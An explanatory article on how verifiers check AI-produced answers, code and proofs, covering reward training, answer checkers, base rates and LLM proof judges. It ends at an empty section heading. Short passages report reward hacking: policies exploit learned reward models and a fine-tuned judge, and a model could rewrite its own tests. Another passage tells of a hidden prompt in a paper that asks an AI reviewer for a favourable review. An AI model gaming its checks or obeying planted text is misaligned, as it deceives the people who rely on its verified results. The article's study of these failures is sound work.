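# Verifying AI reasoning in mathematics, programming and formal proof

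## What a verifier does and what its verdict means

Large language models now produce more mathematics and software than people can read, including numerical answers, proofs in ordinary prose, programs and formal proofs. Anyone who wants to use this output therefore depends on a verifier, which is any procedure, program or model that accepts or rejects an output. The simplest verifiers are a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key. Proof assistants such as Lean are among the most elaborate. People or machines write statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. Developers also train models on verifiers' verdicts, so a verifier's mistakes can affect what those models learn.

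### The parts of a verifier, and its errors

A verifier uses a checking procedure to compare an output with a reference, then returns a verdict, usually just yes or no. The reference can be an answer key, a set of tests, a formal statement, or a specification, which is a precise description of what a program must do. When a language model is asked to decide whether a proof is correct without a written reference, its standard of correctness comes from its training and instructions.

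A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give an everyday example of a false negative, in which the answer key has "1/2", the model writes "0.5", and a program that compares the two as strings of characters finds a mismatch. They also point out that what counts as an error depends on what the designer means by "correct". Accepting a right answer that rests on faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about the answer.

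An error rate depends on the outputs it was measured on, such as the samples that one model produced on one set of problems. Soundness is a stricter property that does not depend on any such sample. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) call a verifier sound if, for every problem, it accepts only acceptable outputs, and complete if, for every problem, it accepts all of them. A verifier that accepts even one unacceptable output is therefore unsound. Their example is a task to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, where the only test checks that the program returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes that test, although it is wrong about every other prime.

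A verifier can accept no wrong output in ten thousand trials and still be unsound, because the trials did not include a wrong output that would fool it. This matters in practice when the outputs come from something searching for ones that pass, rather than from someone making honest mistakes. The theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with access to random numbers challenges a prover, accounts for such a search in its definition of soundness error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes this error as the chance of accepting a false claim even when the prover picks its strategy adversarially. The paper gives bounds below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, for six families of protocol. Few verifiers used on AI output come with such a guarantee.

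Soundness is always relative to a stated reference. It also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a pass to mean what people take it to mean. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a tool that proves that programs written in Rust meet their specifications, and they describe its verdicts as sound with respect to the specification and "up to the trusted computing base". Lean's developers write in its reference manual that one of the checks they describe is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning and that the imported libraries are not cleverly designed to deceive.

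The manual's condition about meaning raises the question of whether the reference expresses what its author wanted, which no checking procedure can settle by itself. This is separate from whether the output meets the reference, and soundness bears only on the latter. A perfectly sound verifier with a badly chosen reference will accept useless outputs, correctly reporting that they meet the reference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the running of reinforcement learning systems, also distinguishes between whether a check ran correctly and whether its criteria capture the task. It adds the concern that the model under examination might interfere with the mechanism that applies the criteria. In the terms used here, a model that can rewrite its own tests has compromised the trusted base.

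### One problem in three forms

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. We can turn this fact into a question with a numerical answer, a programming task or a theorem to prove, and passing verification means something different in each case.

A final-answer question might read, "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?" The reference answer is 100. The checking procedure finds the answer in the model's text, often inside a box that the instructions asked for, and compares it with the reference. A pass shows only that the procedure extracted something it treats as equal to 100, not that the reasoning is correct. A solution that relies on the false rule that the first n odd numbers add up to 10n would pass, because 10n equals the correct sum, n², at n = 10, though at no other positive n. The reference answer can also be wrong. If someone miscounts and adds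 the odd numbers up to 21 instead of 19, they will enter 121, and the checker will reject every correct answer even though its comparison works as intended.

As a programming task, the output is a function that takes n and returns the sum, and the reference might be three tests: 1 should give 1, 2 should give 4, 3 should give 9. A pass certifies that the code returned those values for those inputs when the test program ran it. Now consider a function that computes

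n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so the function passes, but for n = 4 it returns 22 where the right value is 16. It would fail a fourth test at n = 10, but multiplying the product by (n − 10) would make it pass that test too. For any finite list of tests, some wrong function passes them all. Nobody writes that polynomial by accident, and the likely mistake is a loop that stops one term early, which returns 0 for n = 1 and fails at once. Three tests therefore protect fairly well against careless mistakes, but they give no protection against a determined search for a wrong function that passes. They also don't specify what the function should do with a negative n, because whoever wrote them never decided.

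As a theorem, the claim covers every natural number n at once. In Lean, with its community library Mathlib, one can write it like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

The index i runs from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The statement is the reference, and the output is a proof of it. The usual proof is by induction. For n = 0, both sides are zero. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A pass certifies that this exact statement follows from Lean's axioms, even for numbers too large to test, provided that the trusted base is correct. That base is chiefly the kernel, the small program that checks the steps.

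Even so, the certificate covers only the theorem as stated. With "for some n" in place of "for every n", the proof would need only the fact that 1 = 1². Lean would be correct to accept it, but the result would not establish the general law. The theorem also contains no program, so proving it does not show whether any particular program computes the sum.

In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) sorts mathematical tasks by how they are scored. In informal tasks, people judge an argument in prose. Semi-formal tasks add partial checks on individual steps, and in fully formal tasks the kernel determines the result. He shows that the kernel always gives the same verdict on the same proof, whereas two human graders, or one grader on two different days, may disagree about the same text. He calls such a verifier "oracle-like", which seems to me too generous a term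 for determinism alone. A string comparison that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" is also deterministic, and it makes the same mistake every time. The kernel's advantage comes from its soundness relative to the statement, which determinism does not guarantee.

### How verdicts become rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on these verdicts. The model in training, known as the policy, produces several outputs for each problem. A verifier checks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted outputs more probable and rejected ones less so. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 outputs per question and scored each by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier gives 1 to four of the 16 and 0 to the rest, each accepted output scores about +1.73 and each rejected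 one about −0.58 (leaving aside a separate reward for formatting). If all 16 pass, or none do, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the model. The algorithm reinforces the whole of an accepted output, including reasoning that the verifier never examined, and it reinforces false positives exactly as it does correct outputs.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of openly released language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. They replaced that model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct output and 0 otherwise. For about 15,000 mathematics problems, they extracted the final answer and matched it against the key. For another 15,000 prompts, small purpose-built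 functions checked whether the reply obeyed explicit constraints. They presented the method as a simplification of earlier work that had already used answer matching or the results of running code as a training signal. Their gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their smallest model went from 84.3% to 87.6%.

Two months later, DeepSeek-AI's report made the approach famous. DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model R1-Zero for matching final answers, passing tests and keeping to a format, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. With this training, the model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

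### Why an accepted output may still be unlikely to be correct

In both training and use, the important quantity is often the share of accepted outputs that are correct. That share depends on both the verifier's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of candidates that were correct before verification.

Suppose that 1% of candidates are correct, and that a verifier accepts 2% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. These look like respectable error rates. Out of 100,000 candidates, 1,000 are correct, and 900 of those pass. The other 99,000 are wrong, and 1,980 of those pass. That makes 2,880 acceptances, of which 900, or about 31%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are correct, τ the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, then

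share of accepted candidates that are correct = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

With the same verifier and a base rate of 50%, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is 98%. When correct candidates are rare, false positives reduce this share much more than false negatives do. Eliminating false negatives would raise the 31% only to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 48%. To reach 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. The base rate has no effect on the share only when the false-positive rate is exactly zero, as it is for a sound verifier.

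Drawing more candidates does not solve this problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates the chance of submitting a correct answer when one draws N independent candidates for a problem and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. As N grows, this chance rises towards the share given by the formula but does not exceed it. In the example above, 100 candidates include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, but the submitted answer is correct only about 30% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, a correct one is almost certainly present, but the success rate is still 31%. Other selection methods also leave a gap between having a correct candidate and choosing one. Iyengar reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, samples from a small 2024 model included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about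 43%.

The base rate falls as problems get harder, so accepted solutions to hard problems ought to be less trustworthy. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by grouping mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had accepted one solution and rejected another. Human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% to be false positives where two attempts had been enough, 35% at three or four attempts, and 49% at five to eight. Two language models that graded the same material found the same trend but at most about half as many errors. The trend fits the formula but doesn't prove that the base rate is the cause, because models may also make errors on harder problems that are harder to catch. The paper is mainly concerned with right answers reached through broken logic, so these percentages depend on counting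 a bad argument as a wrong output.

One project on open research problems, an extreme case, shows the combined effect of the base rate and the choice of reference. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier that read the proofs in ordinary language passed 212 of the 700. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid arguments for an unintended reading of the question, so checking their steps more carefully would not have exposed them. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, leaving five solutions that seemed new.

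## Checking final answers and constructed objects in mathematics

A program can check answers to most of the mathematics questions used in training without reading any reasoning. It finds the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. This takes so little compute that it can be done millions of times. The program rejects correct answers far more often than it accepts wrong ones.

### From text to verdict

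Suppose the answer key for a probability question says 1/2 and a model ends its solution with "the probability is therefore 0.5". The checker first has to find the answer in that text. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from the AI company Hugging Face, does this with a list of text patterns. According to its documentation, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, it tries answer formats in order from most specific to most general. If a pattern matches in several places, it works backwards from the last match and keeps the first one it can convert into an expression for SymPy, a computer algebra program. This works well when a solution ends with its answer. But if the last line is "the answer is 12, which is less than 15", a pattern that looks for any number will match 15 instead of 12. Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift a model's score on the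 MATH problems by up to 10 points.

Next the checker normalizes both expressions, removing differences that have no mathematical meaning. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language that has several commands for the same fraction and allows spaces almost anywhere. Normalization can also introduce errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of reasoning models, warns that parsing the reference answer directly can alter the expression, so that the checker compares the model's answer with an incorrect reference.

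The fastest comparison checks whether the two answers are the same string of characters. A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A computer algebra system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Some checkers run all three in that order and accept as soon as one succeeds. In the example, the strings differ but the numbers agree, so the answer passes. If the program cannot parse an expression, or the algebra exceeds its time limit, the checker reaches no verdict, and whoever runs it must decide how to score that output.

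### Why no checker can recognize every correct answer

Adding more rules will never produce a complete checker. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968 for expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, multiplication, composition and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. No algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can always decide whether two of them are equal either. The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This makes it possible to take an equation and build an expression that is zero everywhere only if the equation has no whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

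Richardson's theorem does not apply to simpler expressions such as polynomials, which a computer can compare by expanding both and checking that the coefficients match. Most answer keys contain numbers, fractions or short formulas, so the theorem accounts for few of the errors people find in practice.

When algebra doesn't settle whether an equation holds, a checker can substitute numbers. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, evaluate both sides at sampled values and check whether the results agree within a tolerance. They note that agreement is not a formal proof, though a disagreement larger than any rounding error shows that the two sides differ. For example, √(x²) and x agree at every positive x and differ at every negative one, so a checker that samples only positive values will treat them as equal. Limited precision can also hide a difference. The number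 e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹², and a computer working with the usual 16 digits cannot tell them apart. Sampling amounts to a proof only in special cases. For example, two polynomials in one variable with degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 points in exact arithmetic.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

An audit of a checker normally needs someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by taking 4,990 reference answers and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Rejecting one of these rewrites is therefore an error. Xin also made some rewrites that do change the meaning, to look for false positives. In all, 43 kinds of rewriting and four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts. The table gives the share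 of equivalent rewrites that each configuration accepted.

| Configuration | Accepted | Accepted, leaving out synthetic answers | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode (the default) | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
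| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

Comparing the rows requires some caution because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it should handle, so the percentages are based on somewhat different sets. Xin also wrote 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals, and without them the first two configurations change places. Neither point changes the main finding. In its default mode, Math-Verify accepted \frac{1}{2}, the LaTeX for one half, but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Its two modes gave different results on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A published benchmark score therefore depends partly on a setting that papers rarely mention.

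The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite it could parse and returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. But its numerical comparison allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is enough to accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested it on answers that were wrong by one. It rejected all of them where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where the reference was 10,000 or more, so the average false-positive rate of 16.0% on this test comes entirely from large answers. Problems that ask for a large count are also ones where people and models easily make off-by-one errors.

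Xin's percentages are not error rates on real output, because models produce some of these forms more often than others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured those rates in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, generated two answers to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the answers as right or wrong. Its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult set. On general science questions, the figure fell below 60%.

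The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only stronger models solve the harder questions, whose answers tend to take more complicated forms. A checker can thus become less accurate as the models it checks improve, even if its code stays the same.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt more than 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models re-examined these answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that the models had misjudged. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and by differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

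The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while the 14% implied by Huang and colleagues' average is a share of correct answers, so the two figures are compatible. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker rejects 14% of those, or 112. If it also rejects all 200 wrong answers, 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes.

### What better checking gains

In training, false rejections can leave a question with no accepted samples, so the question has no effect on the model. At times early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among eight samples for about 50% of the questions. Based on the two language models' judgments, the true figure was about 35%.

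To recover correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, the team trained a small language model, TinyV, to re-examine its rejections. A model trained with both verifiers averaged 54.46% on four mathematics tests, against 51.82% with Prime Verifier alone. Nearly all of the gain came from one test, a set of 250 problems that the team selected because their answers are hard to check. The score on that test rose from 58.64% to 68.68%, while the average over the other three rose by only 0.2 points. With a second base model, the average over those three tests rose by 1.6 points. The training questions were known to produce false rejections, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary questions. However, the team scored the other three tests with Prime Verifier itself, which could hide improvements on correct answers that it fails to recognize.

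Huang and colleagues tried a similar hybrid, in which a general-purpose language model rechecked the answers that rules had rejected. The model they trained with it averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks instead of 55.0%, but training took about a quarter longer.

Language models have a clearer advantage when the answer is a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gathered 168 such cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people decide which was right. o3 was right in 94% of them. The comparison leaves out cases where both made the same mistake, so 94% is not o3's overall accuracy.

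This flexibility leads to false positives. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept answers with no content. When Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges with symbols such as a lone opening brace, one small mathematics model accepted them 44.4% of the time. The best-performing judges in these tests, two xVerify models, output a verdict without reasoning, and no type of attack that the team highlighted succeeded against them more than 1.1% of the time. High accuracy on a fixed set of answers also did not guarantee good training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that did better than its base model on fixed answers, but the policy trained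 with it learned to exploit it and ended up little better than one trained with rules alone.

### What a match with the key leaves open

A checker with a wrong key rejects correct answers and also accepts any output that repeats the key's mistake. If a language model wrote the key, a similar model is more likely than chance to make the same error. Good figures on how often this happens in mathematics are scarce. The two language models that Xu and colleagues used as annotators found three questions with wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's wrong answers as deliberately bad training labels. Of these "wrong" answers, 16.4% were correct, either because the key was incomplete (for instance, it listed only one of two solutions to an equation) or because the equivalence check had failed.

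A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, and the likelihood of that depends on the answer format. If a model guesses at random among ten options, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 outputs sampled in training earns a reward. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which reduces the chance to 1.6%.

Multiple-choice options also allow shortcuts that work better than guessing. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, so that models had to derive the answer. The score of o3 fell from 69.10% to 62.90%, and that of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 69.33% to 55.58%. Part of the drop is expected because producing an expression is harder than recognizing one. But in one example the team examined, the Qwen model had worked backwards from the listed options. Without them, it made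 false assumptions and missed a valid case.

Expert reviews by Rao and colleagues showed that bad arguments persist even when questions are open-ended. A program can catch some of these errors by checking the equations in a solution. Elimelech and colleagues did this while models were still writing. When an equation failed a numerical test, their system cut off the text after that equation, added a note about the mismatch, and let the model continue. One model's accuracy on symbolic mathematics problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0%, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. Because the system tests each equation in isolation, it cannot detect a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. Catching those requires a verifier that checks the whole argument.

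### Testing the object itself

Some problems ask for an object with certain properties, such as a coloring, a graph or a counterexample to a conjecture. A program can often test the properties directly, so no answer key is necessary. Any valid object passes, including one that the problem's author never thought of, whether it came from a deduction or a lucky guess.

The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 is a striking example. The conjecture, which was decades old, concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n polynomials in those numbers. Such a map has a Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, and wherever this is not zero the map can be inverted in a small neighborhood. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the whole map has an inverse. On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in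 three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three values

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two facts make this a counterexample. The first is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Computing the nine partial derivatives and expanding the determinant shows this, because every term containing x, y or z cancels. Since this is an identity between polynomials, a computer algebra system can check it exactly, without sampling or numerical tolerance.

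The second fact is that different points go to the same place, which is impossible for a map with an inverse. At (0, 0, −1/4) the three values are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the values are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives the same result. Adding more variables and leaving them unchanged refutes the conjecture in higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

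The check is so short that people could immediately repeat it with unrelated tools, without trusting the model or following how it had found the map. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica code. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. They mention that checks in Lean appeared the same day. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several independent mathematicians also confirmed the result.

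Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao also explains why the map sends three points to the same place. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so there are three ways to get the same cubic. The verification uses none of this, and it establishes that the conjecture is false without explaining why.

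Few problems come with a test this clear-cut, so someone usually has to write one. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for 50 olympiad problems in combinatorics. Each problem has its own Python program, which reads an object in a prescribed format and checks the required properties. Language models drafted the instructions and the programs. Human reviewers checked the instructions, and a model-assisted audit compared each program with the original problem. Each program then had to accept a known valid object before a final human inspection. A program that accepted everything would also pass that test, so protection against false positives depends on the audit and the final inspection.

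ComBench also asks for a written proof, which a language model grades, and the two scores can differ considerably. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each produced a valid object in 75.0% of attempts, but their average proof scores ranged from 66.3% to 72.3%. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, built a valid object 40.5% of the time and scored only 24.9% on proofs. Some proofs received high grades even though their object failed the test. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they often found a gap that the high grade did not reflect, such as claiming that an object exists without fully describing it. Other failures may be false negatives, because the program rejects a valid construction written in the wrong format.

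A valid object may also be only half of a solution. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112. Given a layout with 2,112 tiles, a program can confirm that this many are enough by checking that no tiles overlap and that each row and column has one uncovered square. Showing that 2,111 are too few requires a proof, because the claim is about every possible layout.

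Writing a separate test for every problem takes a lot of work, but models can now do much of it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote checking programs for theorems in group theory, ring theory and number theory, to help train another model to find counterexamples. A reader with graduate training then judged 177 of that model's attempts, including 101 that the programs had accepted, and traced no error to the programs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the 101 were a random sample of accepted attempts, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

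Testing is incomplete when the object is a general rule. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) asks models for short programs that define, for example, a bijection (a one-to-one matching between two families of objects). The families are infinite, but the checker can run a program on only finitely many cases. A program could pass by storing the answers to those cases, so the benchmark bans imported modules and limits the length of the code, which leaves little room for a stored table. A language model then assesses whether each passing submission is a meaningful construction, and the paper recommends that an expert mathematician review whatever the model approves.

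## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

A program can check a counterexample by testing a single object, but most theorems make a claim about every case, so someone has to read the proof. The research group Epoch AI calls this work extremely labor-intensive for proofs in ordinary language. Developers now give much of it to language models, called LLM judges in this role. These judges sometimes reject correct proofs or accept flawed ones, and some models accept far more flawed proofs than others.

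### What a grader has to decide

Consider a short proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiply the first k primes and add 1. None of those primes divides the result, because each leaves a remainder of 1. The result is therefore a new prime, and since this works for every k, there are infinitely many primes.

A grader has to ask whether each step follows from the ones before it, and one step here does not. Multiplying the first k primes and adding 1 gives 30,031 for k = 6, which is 59 × 509 and so not a prime. A small change repairs the proof, because any prime factor of the result is a new prime. The repaired proof still has a gap, since it assumes that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Whether a gap like this is acceptable depends on the intended reader. An examiner in a first course on number theory might want to see the assumption proved, while a journal referee would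 regard it as routine.

Proofs also cite theorems, which apply only when their conditions hold. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes both endpoints always has a largest value. The function 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1 but has no largest value there, because the interval leaves out 0. A proof that cites the theorem for 1/x reads just like one that cites it correctly, so the grader has to check the conditions.

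*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, distinguishes fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or extra justification can fix. The slip about 30,031 is recoverable. Its experts read every proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because models often make a trivial slip before the mistake that ruins the proof.

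### Grading procedures

In competitions, expert graders usually use a rubric that divides the points among the steps a solution needs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each problem is worth seven points. A rubric makes marks more consistent, but graders still have to decide how to apply it to an approach it does not cover.

An LLM judge reads the problem and the proof, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict or a score. If it also has a reference solution, it can look for the same key steps, but it may then mark down a valid proof that takes another route. Without a reference solution, it needs its own idea of what a correct solution looks like. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges without reference solutions on problems whose final answers were known but hidden from the judges. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare.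 Their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong, and 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study found that judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. This can show where an argument went wrong, and in training it can reward good steps in a failed attempt. To get an overall score, developers may take the lowest step score or multiply the scores. Multiplying penalizes longer solutions. If a model gives each of 20 steps a 95% chance of being correct, the product is only 36%. Step scores also work poorly for some flaws, such as a missing case, which isn't an error in any particular step.

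Process reward models learn from labeled steps, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known training set, are wrong. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. Much of what the policy had learned was therefore a style that the reward model scored highly.

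DeepSeek-AI's DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is a model trained to find flaws in its own proofs. The developers first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They also checked whether the listed flaws were real, so that the verifier could not earn reward by inventing them. The proof-writing model then had to assess each proof it wrote. It was rewarded for the accuracy of the assessment as well as for the proof, so it earned more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it.

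Kong and colleagues also rewarded the quality of criticism when they trained a separate verifier, using another model to compare its explanations with expert annotations. This verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, while one rewarded only for correct verdicts rejected 67.3%. Both accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections is only a few proofs.

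LLM judges are also vulnerable to instructions contained in the text they are judging. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden prompt asking for a favorable review. The prompt was tiny and matched the color of the graph it was in, so a human reader would probably have missed it. The publisher retracted the paper.

### Agreement with experts

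To test judges, Kong and colleagues collected 888 proofs written by models and had experts with doctoral-level training assess them. The table shows how some of the judges scored when they had no reference solution. In the last column, a judge gets credit for rejecting a proof only to the extent that its explanation matches the experts' analysis.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when the explanation counts |
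|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but it also accepted 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was much better at catching invalid proofs, though it rejected about one valid proof in five. If half of a batch of proofs were valid, about 75% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid. If only one in ten were valid, the figure would be 25%.

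These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues picked proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts and removed the easy cases. Companies have also released stronger models since.

The wrongful rejections fell almost entirely into two categories. In *over-strict penalization*, the judge treats a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. This accounted for 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrongful rejections. In *interpretation mismatch*, the judge rejects a proof because it reads the problem or proof differently. This accounted for none of GPT-5.5's wrongful rejections, but 5 of the 17 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller and much more lenient judge. Over-strictness is the less worrying fault when a person can review and dismiss the objection, but in an automatic pipeline it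 discards good proofs.

Most of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning (74 of 112) or structural errors, such as an incomplete argument (25 of 112). When it wrote proofs itself, structural errors caused only 2 of its 94 failures. So a model that rarely makes a certain kind of mistake can still miss it in someone else's proof. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to reject more valid proofs as well, so writing ability was a poor guide to overall accuracy in judging proofs.

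The same judge can score much higher on different material. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to check solutions to competition problems, first for the right final answer and then for a complete justification. This procedure was 93.5% accurate on 200 randomly chosen solutions. The model had an answer key, and the solutions were not selected for difficulty. The team measured accuracy against the verdicts of another model, GPT-5.4, with manual review wherever the two disagreed, so an error that both models missed would have counted as agreement.

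### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

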